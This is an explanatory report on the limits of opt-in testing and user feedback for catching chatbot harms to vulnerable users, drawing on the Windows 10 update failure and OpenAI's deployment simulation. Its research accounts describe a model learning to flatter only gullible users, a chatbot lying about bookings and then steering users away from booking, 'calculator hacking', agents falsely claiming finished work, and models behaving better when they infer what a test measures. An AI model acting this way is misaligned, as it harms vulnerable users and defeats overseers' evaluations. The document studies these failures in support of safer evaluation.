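| What the model does | Points from the 98% | Points from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Singling out the 2% gains only 0.02 points per user, but training pushes the model towards doing so because it gives the highest score available. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal contributed to flattery so widespread in April 2025 that users noticed it within two days. If the flattery had reached only the people who wanted it, users might never have complained publicly.

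Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models for sycophancy and toxic language using standard tests. With 2% of users rewarding encouragement, the scores were no different from before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the models' test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. In a different setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, filtering out bad conversations stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

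Simulated users can't show how common such people are or what they would reward, because the researchers chose the 2% figure and a language model following their instructions supplied the feedback. A real person tempted by drugs might be furious with a chatbot that encouraged them, or might thank it at night and complain the next morning. Real people also reveal their state of mind less clearly than a written character description does, although the result held even when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible. The experiment also did not measure harm, since no real person took the advice.

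It still has serious implications for opt-in testing. In the earlier example, a cohort of 10,000 volunteers contained 3 people with heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. If a model behaved badly only when it detected such attachment, the other 9,997 testers could use it for months and truthfully report that it was fine. The 3 who saw the bad behaviour would be the most likely to give it a thumbs-up. Recruiting more testers of the usual kind would only add favourable reports.

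It would also be harder for healthy testers to stand in for vulnerable ones. A rested woman who types in the message about the bus timetable may get a sensible reply because the rest of her account is full of recipes and spreadsheets. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by giving one trained model pairs of conversations that differed only in the user's character traits and comparing its replies. A company can run thousands of such pairs without putting anyone at risk. But it has to guess which signs a model might respond to, so it would help to base the pairs on real conversations with people who later came to harm.

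### How users rated real conversations

Anthropic's study of disempowerment, by Sharma and colleagues, gives some evidence on whether real users reward harmful replies. Among more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, the potentially distorting ones received a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up. This held for all three kinds of distortion (of beliefs, value judgments and actions), and the pattern was similar across subjects.

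Conversations still received more thumbs-up than average when the transcript showed that users had actually adopted a false belief. They received far fewer when it showed that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't really theirs. Many of these users had expressed regret. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me".

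So people can report harm that they recognise. If a man sends his girlfriend an ultimatum scripted by a chatbot and she leaves him, he knows that something went wrong and may well blame the chatbot. But a man who has come to believe that his colleagues are spying on him thinks the chatbot has helped him see the truth. Most users in his position continued to believe what they had been told, and some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. If they were testers, their feedback would count in the model's favour.

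These ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to give them. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the distorting part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, all three kinds of distorting conversation scored above average, which would be surprising if people generally disliked them.

The more severe the signs of vulnerability in a transcript, the more often the researchers' classifier found potential for distortion, and the more often that potential led to actual distortion. Claude may have treated vulnerable users worse, but there are other possible explanations. People in distress ask about different things, and they more often ask a chatbot to make decisions for them. The same language model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so signs of distress could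 have influenced both ratings.

The ratings also don't show that training on feedback made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. Anthropic had trained this one to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the model favoured. Selecting those replies didn't make disempowering ones much more or much less common, so the model was evidently less biased towards them than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

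### Users who object and users who are grateful

Many people do notice flattery. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. Some users had sent the same prompt to several chatbots and found that others criticised what ChatGPT praised. Others asked one question in different tones and saw the answer change to suit the tone. Many complaints were about annoyances, such as having to read a compliment before every answer, which one user had learned to skip. A company that counted these complaints as reports of harm would greatly overestimate the harm.

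A few complaints came from people the behaviour had apparently hurt. One user with anxiety said that ChatGPT gave them statistics about illnesses whenever they asked, without pushback, and that this kept them in a cycle of worry. A vulnerable person can therefore recognise a harm and describe it clearly. This is probably more common with anxiety, where people often know their fears are excessive, than with delusions, where they usually don't.

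Another user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, and gave up after learning that the praise meant little. This user noticed the harm only when the flattery stopped convincing them, and would probably have been one of the happiest participants in a two-week test before then.

Others were grateful for the validation. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concerns. They counted words associated with emotions, so both figures are rough. People who had been through trauma or had little support said that ChatGPT's reassurance had helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through autistic meltdowns, and some credited it with saving their lives.

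Nobody can check these accounts, and people might write much the same thing if validation had isolated them from their families. But some of the writers are probably right. A woman who has just left a violent husband may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. If her husband describes the same marriage to a chatbot and gets the same reply, it could make him more dangerous. Both might give the reply a thumbs-up, and a stranger reading only his account might approve of it too. To tell the two cases apart, a company would need to know what happened in the marriage, and it can't reliably learn that from the ratings or the transcripts.

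## Volunteer reports that arrived and were missed: Windows 10 and ChatGPT

A company can miss a harm even when testers recognise and report it. In October 2018 Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some people's files. Members of Windows Insider, its opt-in testing programme, had been reporting lost files for months.

### How the update deleted files

Windows keeps a user's documents and pictures in standard folders on the main drive. Users can redirect these folders, for example to a second drive with more space. Windows then treats the new location as the Documents folder, but any files the user didn't move stay in the old one.

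Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains the fault. After the previous update, in April, people with redirected folders had complained about extra, empty copies of those folders. Microsoft wrote code to remove the copies. Combined with another change, this code deleted the old folders even if they still contained files. Someone who had redirected Documents to drive D but left ten years of letters on drive C would have lost the letters. Some people had redirected folders without knowing it, because an early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, did it when they turned on automatic saving and left their existing files in the old folders.

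Microsoft released the update on 2 October, and Thurrott, a news site about Microsoft, dates its withdrawal to 6 October. The company said it had received reports of actual data loss for 1 in 10,000 installations. That figure leaves out anyone who had not yet noticed a loss or reported it. It also covers only a self-selected group, because at that stage people had to click "check for updates" to get the update. They may have been more likely than most people to own a second drive.

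Microsoft's general measures of quality showed no sign of a problem. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018), customer service calls had been falling for three years, and users had rated the April version more highly than any earlier version of Windows 10. Over 700 million devices were running Windows 10. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the update would have deleted files on about 70,000 of them, too few to change an average noticeably.

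### A hundred cases in a million

Insiders report problems through an app called the Feedback Hub. In 2018, anyone who found an existing report of their problem could upvote it instead of writing a new one. *How Windows Insider Feedback Influences Windows 10 Development* (Sawaya, 2015) described an algorithm that turned heavily upvoted reports into tasks for Microsoft's engineers. Engineers could also search all the reports, and they received regular emails listing new and trending ones regardless of votes.

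If a million testers install an update that deletes files for 1 in 10,000 of them, about 100 will lose files. By the rule of three, even 30,000 testers would give a 95% chance of at least one case. The Insider programme had 16.5 million members, according to WinBuzzer, so it was easily large enough to produce reports of a fault this rare.

The Insider program's size also made reports of lost files hard to see. If all 100 people who lost files write their own reports, each report may have only one vote. Even if they all vote for the same report, it gets 100 votes, while an ugly new icon that annoys 5% of the million testers gets 500 if one in a hundred of those people votes. Sawaya says Insiders sent more than 3 million pieces of feedback in a little over eight months, or about 12,000 a day. 100 reports of lost files spread over three months would be about one a day among those 12,000.

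Microsoft had tried to solve part of this problem with a feature that grouped similar reports and added up their votes. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* quotes Rafael Rivera, who follows Microsoft closely. He found many reports of data loss that the feature had failed to group. They had few upvotes, and he concluded that they "got buried in the noise". OnMSFT's *Microsoft updates its Windows Insider Feedback Hub* reproduces his post of 6 October, which includes examples from as early as three months before.

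### Why Microsoft missed the reports

Microsoft confirmed the fault and the rate, but didn't explain in its accounts why it failed to act on the Insiders' reports. Most journalists blamed the voting system. BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft* offered a lack of upvotes as one of several possible reasons, while Neowin's *Microsoft's silence on the Windows 10 1809 delay is deafening* stated it as fact. Microsoft's response is consistent with this explanation. On 9 October it began asking people to rate the severity of the problems they reported, and said this would help it notice serious problems "even when feedback volume is low".

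Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gives a different explanation, based on unnamed sources. Engineers did see the reports but mistook them for an older, harmless problem. For two years, a few Insiders a month had reported that an update had deleted their files, but Windows had logged them into a temporary account, and their files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft added a pop-up message to explain this. When people whose files really had been deleted reported it in the same words, engineers assumed they were in temporary accounts too.

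If this is right, a severity rating would not have helped much, because someone who wrongly believes that their files are gone will also choose the highest rating. Contacting a few of these people to ask whether their files had turned up would have been more useful. After reading fifty transcripts from testers pretending to be deluded, a chatbot company's staff could make the same mistake and assume that someone who really is deluded is also pretending.

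However, the temporary account can't explain everything. Softpedia's *Is Microsoft Ignoring Windows 10 Bug Reports* describes a second fault in the same update, which let files copied from a ZIP archive overwrite existing ones without warning. An Insider had also reported this fault before the release. According to Neowin, Microsoft also skipped Release Preview, the last opt-in stage before the public release. That stage might have produced more reports of the lost files, but Microsoft already had reports it wasn't acting on.

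### Rating severity

The new severity rating ran from 1 to 5 according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Wants Users to Rate Bug Severity*, or from 1 to 10 according to Windows Central. Both articles predicted that some people would exaggerate. Even so, the rating could make serious reports much easier to find. If 1% of 12,000 daily reports gave a trivial problem the top rating, staff would have about 120 false alarms to read alongside the one report of lost files, which a small team could manage.

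The benefit disappears if the company multiplies severity by votes. The ugly icon, with 500 votes and a severity of 1, would score 500, and a report of lost files with one vote and a severity of 5 would score 5. Someone has to read the most severe reports even if they have few votes.

In August 2019 Microsoft stopped using votes for problems but kept them for suggestions. Microsoft's *Feedback Hub* (2019) explained that "problems are not a matter of popularity." People who found a similar report could now add their own description of what had happened, which is more useful to an engineer than a vote.

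### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People also report their experiences of chatbots in public without a company asking them to. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The study's aim was to trace ChatGPT's effects on society in general, and one of its two main findings was a rise in emotional engagement with the chatbot.

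The researchers used software to convert each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then had an algorithm look for 128 recurring features instead of choosing topics themselves in advance. They set aside 42 features that were too general, too rare or off the subject, and a language model labelled which posts had each of the other 86. They then plotted each feature's share of daily posts as a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases.

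The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The slope of both trends increased on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Dai and colleagues don't claim to prove that GPT-4o caused the rise. The dates on either side of May on their list were in January and July 2024, so a rise that began in April or June would probably also have appeared as a bend in May. OpenAI introduced a memory feature in April, which could have contributed.

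Forum posts also reflect what people consider worth posting, which can differ from what they do. The share of posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, probably because programming with ChatGPT had become routine or people had moved to specialist forums. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated. But the forum's posters are not all enthusiasts, since about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before.

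### An alarm in October 2024

Dai and colleagues also tested whether someone watching the forum at the time could have noticed the change. Checking for an increase every day creates a statistical problem, because even random variation will eventually produce a day that looks alarming. Their method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets each day that a topic's share of posts has grown by more than 5% over its past average. If the day's share is *x* and the past average is *a*, the gambler's money is multiplied by

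1 + λ(*x* − 1.05*a*),

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, set using earlier days' results. If the topic has not grown by more than 5%, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $30 is at most 1 in 30. A company watching three topics could therefore sound an alarm whenever one of them reached $30, and the overall chance of a false alarm would be at most 10%, however long it kept watching.

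The method is slow when a topic is rare. If a topic doubled from 2% to 4% of posts, the gambler would gain at most 1.9% a day and need about six months to reach $30.

Monitoring three topics would have triggered an alarm on 29 October 2024 about emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant. Monitoring 64 topics requires stronger evidence for each, but would have delayed the alarm only until mid-December. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, and the earliest press report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai and colleagues know of appeared that May.

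This would have been harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. The researchers picked out the therapy topic by hand, knowing how important it had become. The monitor would also have raised an alarm about "gratitude toward ChatGPT" at about the same time, and few people would have thought that dangerous. A version of the monitor built on posts up to March 2023 never raised an alarm about therapy, probably because it was bad at recognising posts on that topic.

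OpenAI would also have learned less from the alarm than the dates suggest. It had already mentioned emotional reliance as a possible concern in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, and newspapers were writing about chatbot therapy by that autumn. The alarm would have added evidence that this use was growing, but not that it was harmful, since a fifth of the posts about therapy were also personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped.

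### Complaints about GPT-5

The strongest reaction came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts expressed hatred of a new version, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or complained of missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 of these, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, and Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much this use matters to people.

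That is a reasonable interpretation, but the two percentages measure different things. The 1.9% is a share of messages. Someone who sends a hundred messages a day about spreadsheets and one about being lonely contributes about 1% of their messages to that category, however much that one message matters to them. The 30.5% is a share of complaints on one forum, in the week when OpenAI took away the model that many of the people complaining were attached to. The figures therefore don't show that attached users were about 23 times as likely to complain as anyone else, which would be true if 1.9% of users had written 30.5% of the complaints. They also don't show what proportion of users were attached to ChatGPT, let alone how many it had harmed.

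### Lost files and growing dependence

A user who finds his Documents folder empty after a Windows 10 update knows that something has gone wrong and has good reason to blame the update. Engineers can check his report by redirecting a folder on a spare computer and installing the same update. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to notice and attribute, because it develops gradually over months and a period of loneliness could explain it just as well.

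The person may not consider the attachment a harm either, and may be right. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, quotes one user who said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another called the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Many people would notice how strong such an attachment was only when the company removed the model. They would then report the removal as the problem, probably with the highest severity rating.

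Volunteer reports are therefore useful for detecting a harm but not for estimating how common it is. Ten reports from a million testers could mean that ten people were harmed, or 1,000 if only one in a hundred reported it. Most people who lost files would probably complain to someone, but nobody knows what share of people who became dependent on a chatbot would, and it may be close to zero.

One clear report is enough to raise an alarm if someone follows it up. If a tester sends in a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the company can run the same conversation a thousand times on the new model and count how often it does so again. The volume of reports is less of an obstacle than it was in 2018, because a small language model can now label more than 100,000 forum posts. A person still has to ask the tester what happened next. In the Windows 10 case, that might have been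 enough to tell whether a folder had been deleted or the tester was just signed in to a temporary account.

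## Opt-in chat logs checked against real ChatGPT traffic

In June 2026 OpenAI described replaying hundreds of thousands of ordinary ChatGPT conversations on a new model, without waiting for anyone to complain. It also replayed conversations that volunteers had agreed to make public, then compared both sets of results with how ChatGPT behaved after release. This is one of the few direct tests of whether chatbot data from volunteers represent the target population.

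### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
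3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade each reply against a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies showing each one is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Suppose a woman told GPT-5.2 in January 2026 that her husband never listens to her, and GPT-5.2 suggested raising it over dinner. The researchers would delete that suggestion, give GPT-5.4 her message and everything before it, and grade GPT-5.4's reply, which she would never see.

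The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered only the versions that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

Three of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concern vulnerable users. "Mental health" covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. "Emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and "self-harm" covers unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. No category covers ordinary sycophancy, such as praising a hopeless business plan or taking the user's side in a quarrel.

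### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on changes of at least 1.5-fold in how often a misbehaviour occurred. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 of 13 (54%).

Those 13 changes come from three successive releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and the difficult prompts in 2 of 4. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures involved extremism. Neither the old model nor the new one gave any bad replies in those cases, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without them, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but by a much smaller margin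 than in the percentages for all 13 changes. The comparison also leaves out mental health and emotional reliance.

The simulation can also predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did not beat a simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on an overall score (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. This pattern is hard to act on because a company doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

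The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The replay should have reproduced the model's real rates, but in some categories it did not. They suspect the cause was the software they used to run the model, which they have since changed. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

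### Delusions, dependence and self-harm

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues give the forecast and the real rate for every category. The table shows bad replies per 100,000 for the three categories that matter most for vulnerable users.

| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
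| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

In all three categories, assuming no change would have given a better forecast than the simulation did. The simulation was furthest off on emotional reliance. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage dependence slightly less often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did so about two and a half times as often.

The errors for mental health and self-harm could be due to chance because bad replies of these kinds are so rare. In a sample of 200,000 replies, about 6 would be bad at the forecast rate for mental health and about 10 at the real rate. For emotional reliance the figures are 21 and 64, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

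Part of the threefold error on emotional reliance must have been technical, because a perfect copy of ChatGPT would have produced at most a 2.5-fold error. Another possible cause is that users wrote differently to the new model. A reply that encourages dependence may be more likely once a conversation has become intimate, and a replay includes only the intimacy that developed with the old model. The researchers briefly tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates overall, but this may not hold for emotional reliance.

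Even an accurate forecast couldn't show whether a few users received most of the bad replies, because it counts replies rather than users. Accurate forecasts also don't show that the grading is right. The same model graded replies before and after release, so if it regularly missed subtle encouragement of a delusion, both rates would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Conversations that volunteers gave away

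All these forecasts used OpenAI's private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers who built WildChat let people use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, if they agreed to have their conversations recorded and published without identifying details.

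WildChat's users chose to take part, as alpha testers would, but probably for different reasons. ChatGPT users had to pay a monthly fee for GPT-4 during most of that period, so WildChat's free offer may have attracted people who couldn't afford the fee, as well as developers who already used the site. WildChat's users supplied transcripts, so they didn't need to recognise a bad reply.

Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared each category's rate with its rate in real ChatGPT traffic.

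For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the WildChat forecasts differed from the real rates by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A forecast of 5 bad replies per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate between about 0.5 and 55.

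Sheahan and Carroll call these forecasts "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given that the conversations were two to three years old. The forecasts can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, but much of that may reflect only that some failures are always more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and reinforced delusional or manic beliefs in about 5, and a company could learn which is more common without a new method.

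Choosing between two models is a harder test and closer to the decision a company has to make. If WildChat's bias were the same for every model, it would cancel out in the comparison. Using WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. So some of the bias cancels, but a company that relied on WildChat would still pick the wrong model about one time in three.

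Besides coming from volunteers, WildChat's conversations are older than current ChatGPT traffic, come from another website and contain earlier replies by much weaker models. The test can't show how much each difference contributed to the errors. But the modest average error suggests that volunteering did not badly distort the rates of ordinary conversational failures, unless several biases cancelled out.

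### Where the volunteers' conversations failed

Errors in the forecasts based on WildChat were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. These six mostly involve agents carrying out longer tasks, and include lying about what a tool did and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. A few enormous misses probably account for most of the difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of 11.

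The likely reason is that WildChat contains very few tasks of this kind. Weighting can't supply tasks that are absent, which is the positivity problem again, with conversations instead of people. OpenAI can avoid the problem by replaying its own agents' work, but outsiders have no such records. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing that model.

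Having too few intimate conversations could cause similar errors about emotional reliance. Sheahan and Carroll say they had expected that voluntarily shared conversations might not represent sensitive uses. Someone who thinks his colleagues are spying on him is unlikely to agree to have his chats published, and a teenager hiding self-harm from her parents might also refuse, even if both talk to ChatGPT every night.

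Neither publication gives numbers for WildChat's errors on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The paper shows errors by category only in a chart, averaged over three models. The reassuring overall results cover 19 categories, so they are weak evidence about these three.

Even a representative sample of 100,000 messages would contain few relevant cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 10 in 100,000. At GPT-5.4's real rate, the sample would contain about 5 replies that reinforced delusional or manic beliefs, and chance could easily make it 2 or 9. If the conversations that prompt such replies were a third as common in WildChat as in real ChatGPT traffic, the expected number would be 1.7, with an 18% chance of finding none.

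WildChat's conversations are also short. About 67% of those in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A model has far more opportunity to go wrong when a user brings up the same subject, such as a bus timetable, for the fortieth time. WildChat's conversations also took place on a public website, without months of stored ChatGPT memory.

WildChat has one advantage for studying vulnerable users, because an outsider with a good grading model could judge replies on mental health or emotional reliance about as well as OpenAI can. When OpenAI grades replies for problems such as lying about tools, its grading model can read the hidden reasoning behind them, which outsiders usually can't see. The researchers don't use that reasoning to grade replies on mental health or emotional reliance. An outsider could also test other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll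 replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations on 15 models from four companies, though they used an OpenAI model to grade the replies.

### Who is missing from the ChatGPT traffic

The real ChatGPT traffic used as the benchmark was incomplete. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, OpenAI staff, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history, and conversations with attached files.

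Excluding staff and businesses probably makes little difference to the three categories above. Excluding Temporary Chats and people who withhold their data could matter much more, because a person with something painful or shameful to discuss has a reason to choose more privacy. But many people who withhold their data may only be protecting their employer's secrets.

An invented example shows how this could affect the benchmark. Suppose that 10% of messages are hidden from the researchers, and that replies reinforce delusions at a rate of 5 per 100,000 in the visible messages and 25 in the hidden ones. The true rate is then

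0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 per 100,000.

The benchmark would show 5, which is 29% too low. A WildChat forecast of 5 would match the benchmark perfectly but would also be 29% too low, because people who value their privacy are probably missing from both WildChat and the benchmark.

Even so, the benchmark excludes far fewer people than an opt-in test would, because users are included unless they object or choose a private chat.

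### Replayed conversations and live testers

Replaying recent traffic is usually better than recruiting testers for finding out how often a model misbehaves in ordinary conversation. The traffic includes people who would never apply to test software, such as a woman who talks to ChatGPT every night because nobody else is awake, and it keeps everything they wrote earlier in the conversation. If a model had learned to treat dependent users differently, as one did in the 2024 experiment with simulated users, a replay could expose this when a cheerful tester might not.

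Replay also avoids the main ethical objection to recruiting vulnerable people, because nobody receives the untested reply. The remaining concern is privacy, since people who let a company use their chats to improve its models may not have expected it to replay their most distressed conversations on each new version. OpenAI removes identifying information first and reports only totals. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to publication, which gives outsiders clearer permission to use their chats but probably makes the collection less representative.

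Live testers may also change how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. It classified about 5% of both real and replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 99% of tasks in traditional evaluations. Many of the misclassified real conversations came from users who were informally testing the model's abilities, as keen early-access testers are likely to do.

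A model's behavior may change less when it detects a test than when it infers what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models made safe choices less often in tests of agents than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and the effect went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The models were working as agents on long tasks, so the result may not apply to conversation. If it does, a tester who types "I'm having a manic episode, what should I do?" may get a better reply than someone who is manic and doesn't know it.

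A grading model has no stake in the conversation, so it can look for sycophancy without relying on users to notice it. Half the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment noticed no difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a candid one. But somebody has to tell the grader what to look for. The search for new misbehaviours in step 3 is meant to solve this. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single success, and the fault was fairly common. The researchers assume that the search finds any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. For GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore expect to find only faults that occurred in about 3 or more of every 100,000 replies.

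Live testers can report that a model "feels off" before anyone has defined the problem, as OpenAI's own staff did in April 2025. They can also use a model in ways the previous one didn't allow. Red teamers showed signs of attachment to a humanlike voice, a response that replaying typed conversations from early 2024 could not have revealed. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new failures that existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access.

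Replay also stops after one reply. If GPT-5.4 tells the man with the bus timetable to resign, the researchers can count that as a bad reply, but they can't learn whether he would have laughed, argued or written his resignation letter. After a better reply, he might have gone to bed or kept asking until the model gave in. Some of this pressure appears in replays of ChatGPT traffic, because the researchers pick messages from any point in a conversation, including points where the user is already arguing, though with the old model.

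OpenAI fills part of this gap with simulated users. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies. The simulated user can react to the new model, but another model generates its reactions, which may not resemble those of a person in distress.

Finding out whether a new model makes people lonelier, more certain of a false belief or less willing to apologise requires people who talk to it and answer questions afterwards, preferably with random assignment to the old or the new version. These people will nearly always be volunteers. Following them over time can also show the sort of gradual change that Ibrahim and colleagues measured over three weeks. Replayed conversations can't measure any of these effects, however many are used, because the replayed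 replies don't affect anyone.

Rare failures are hard to detect with either method. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million of them. But replaying another million conversations is much cheaper than recruiting another million testers. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. For vulnerable users, that could mean choosing conversations with signs of mania or attachment. Replaying 10,000 of these on both the old and the new model would give OpenAI far more evidence about how each treats such people than 3 volunteers could.
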